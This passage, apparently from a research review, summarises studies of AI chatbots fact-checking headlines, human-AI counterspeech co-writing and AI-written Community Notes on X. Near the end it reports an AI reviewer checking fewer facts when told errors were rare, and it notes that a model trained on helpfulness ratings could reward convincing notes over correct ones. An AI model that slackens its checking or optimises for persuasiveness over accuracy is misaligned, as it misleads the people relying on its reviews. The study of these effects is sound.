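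The harm was clearer where ChatGPT's answers were wrong or uncertain. Belief in the four true headlines that it labeled false fell by 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines that it gave uncertain answers about rose by 9. Its uncertain answers often began with "It is possible that", which some readers may have taken as mild support. However, with only two headlines, something else about them could explain the rise.

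The comparison with human fact-checks isn't quite fair to ChatGPT. DeVerna and colleagues collected the human fact-check data a year later, and those fact-checks were all correct and began with a plain verdict. The human fact-checks raised discernment mainly by increasing belief in true headlines, only three of which ChatGPT confirmed. The experiment therefore compares clear answers with vague ones as much as it compares people with machines. DeVerna described the model as "now outdated" in PsyPost's *ChatGPT fact checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*.

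In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) used a newer model, GPT-5.1 with web search, in two experiments with 705 Americans. They set up one chatbot to search left-leaning outlets and write from a left-leaning perspective, and another to do the same on the right. Both also had to consult fact-checking sites where possible. In the first experiment, participants used both chatbots, and in the second they chose one. Participants rated their trust in eight headlines from 1 to 5, discussed each with a chatbot for as long as they liked, and rated it again.

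| Average change in trust | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True headline, chatbot says true | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True headline, chatbot says false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True headline, chatbot says unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False headline, chatbot says false | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False headline, chatbot says true | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False headline, chatbot says unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

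When a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, participants' trust in the headline fell about as much as it rose when the chatbot correctly called it true. Participants were less easily persuaded that a false headline was true. Readers might likewise believe a counterspeech reply that denies a true statistic, at least until the poster links to the source.

The chatbots gave the right verdict on between 80% and 91% of headlines, depending on the chatbot and whether the headline was true, so they helped more often than they harmed. In the first experiment, a chatbot that always chose between "true" and "false" would have had to be right about 51% of the time to raise average trust in true headlines. ChatGPT 3.5 would have fallen short, since it called three of the true headlines true and four of them false. This difference in accuracy could help explain why the two studies reached different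 conclusions. He and colleagues also point to their use of more recent headlines and of live conversations instead of a single fixed answer.

In one study, a verdict of "unverifiable" lowered trust in false headlines, while in another, ChatGPT's vaguer answers raised belief in them. A plain label may work better than a vague answer, but neither study compared the two directly.

The chatbots' politics made little difference to how much they changed people's trust in headlines. Given a choice, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one. But people also updated their views after talking to a chatbot from the other side, and a correct verdict lowered their trust in false headlines no matter how far they thought the chatbot's politics were from their own.

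No participants rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from being asked again or from guessing what the researchers wanted. The researchers also did not assign the wrong verdicts at random, so the headlines the chatbots got wrong may have been the ones people were least sure about.

### Dividing the work between people and models

*The GenAI Catch-22* (2026) summarises research showing that newsroom guidelines almost always require people to supervise AI. But supervision can take several forms, and each leaves different errors unchecked.

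| Division of work | What people check | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Model drafts, expert edits | The reply against supplied documents | Facts missing from the documents, and whatever the editor overlooks |
| Person supplies the idea, model words it | Whether the reply expresses their view | Facts that the person doesn't look up |
| Model writes, many users rate | Whether the text is helpful | Errors that most raters find plausible |
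| Model drafts, users suggest changes, model revises | Each draft, if enough users read it | Corrections that the model ignores, and mistakes in later versions |

Expert editing works best on errors that are visible in the draft. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that a lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a model-written document, but nothing in the document shows that an important case is missing. The lawyer would have to redo the research to find it. The editor of the Obama reply had an easier task because the missing date was in the supplied fact-check. Ontario's protest bill lapsed after the April 2023 fact-check, so an editor working from that fact-check would need a new search to find this out.

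Letting a person supply the idea gives them more control over the message. Schmidt and Koch (2026), in *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech*, tested this approach with ten people, who entered their own thoughts on a hateful comment and received three drafts to edit. Other participants rated the assisted replies higher for empathy, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 3.1 for unassisted ones. But the raters agreed little with each other, and the writers had already answered the same comments once without help. Replies also took longer with the tool, averaging 3.9 minutes instead of 2.5.

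It also did little for accuracy. The model had examples of earlier counterspeech but no evidence about the claim. Participants wanted help with factual arguments, but several found that asking for a fact-based reply often made no difference. Some participants, especially those who belonged to the group under attack, also disliked how the model tended to express sympathy for the hateful writer.

On X's Community Notes, people and AI models both write notes but only people rate them, as *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed. A note appears publicly when users who normally disagree rate it helpful. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who run the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a single AI writer produced 52% of the notes that reached this status in June 2026. However, 30% of the posts with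 a helpful note had no AI-written note. Miller and colleagues also report that human notes often do well on fast-changing topics.

In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning users all rated the AI notes higher on average. The advantage was largest for posts about health and conspiracy theories and negligible for posts about AI-generated content.

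These results measure helpfulness, not accuracy. Requiring agreement across political divides should filter out many partisan notes, but it protects less against errors that both sides find plausible. In experiments by He and colleagues, participants often accepted wrong verdicts, which suggests that such errors could get through. The main AI writer also uses a model trained on what people previously found helpful, which could reward convincing notes as well as correct ones.

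X has also tried letting users correct the model's drafts. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) examined 19,146 versions of these collaborative notes and found that the final versions were more helpful than the first drafts. The model sensibly favoured suggestions that criticised a source, but it adopted only 38% of them, compared with 1% of those that expressed a value judgement.

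Only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 9.0% of notes by people and 14.1% of notes by AI alone. Collaborative notes tended to cover posts that nobody else had addressed, and half of them had five raters or fewer, so the lower rate doesn't show that human suggestions make notes worse. Only 41% of the people who rated a first version returned to rate the second, so someone who spots an error often won't see whether the model fixed it.

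All these arrangements depend on people continuing to check carefully. Si, Goyal and colleagues had 80 crowdworkers check claims with either a model's explanations or a search engine (*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*). The explanations helped, except when they were wrong but convincing.

Editors may also check less carefully if most of the drafts they see are good. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this on an AI reviewer, which looked up about seven fewer facts per draft when it was told that 3% of drafts were faulty. The real figure was 30%. People may behave differently, but a charity could test its editors by adding a few drafts with known errors to their queue and counting how many they catch.
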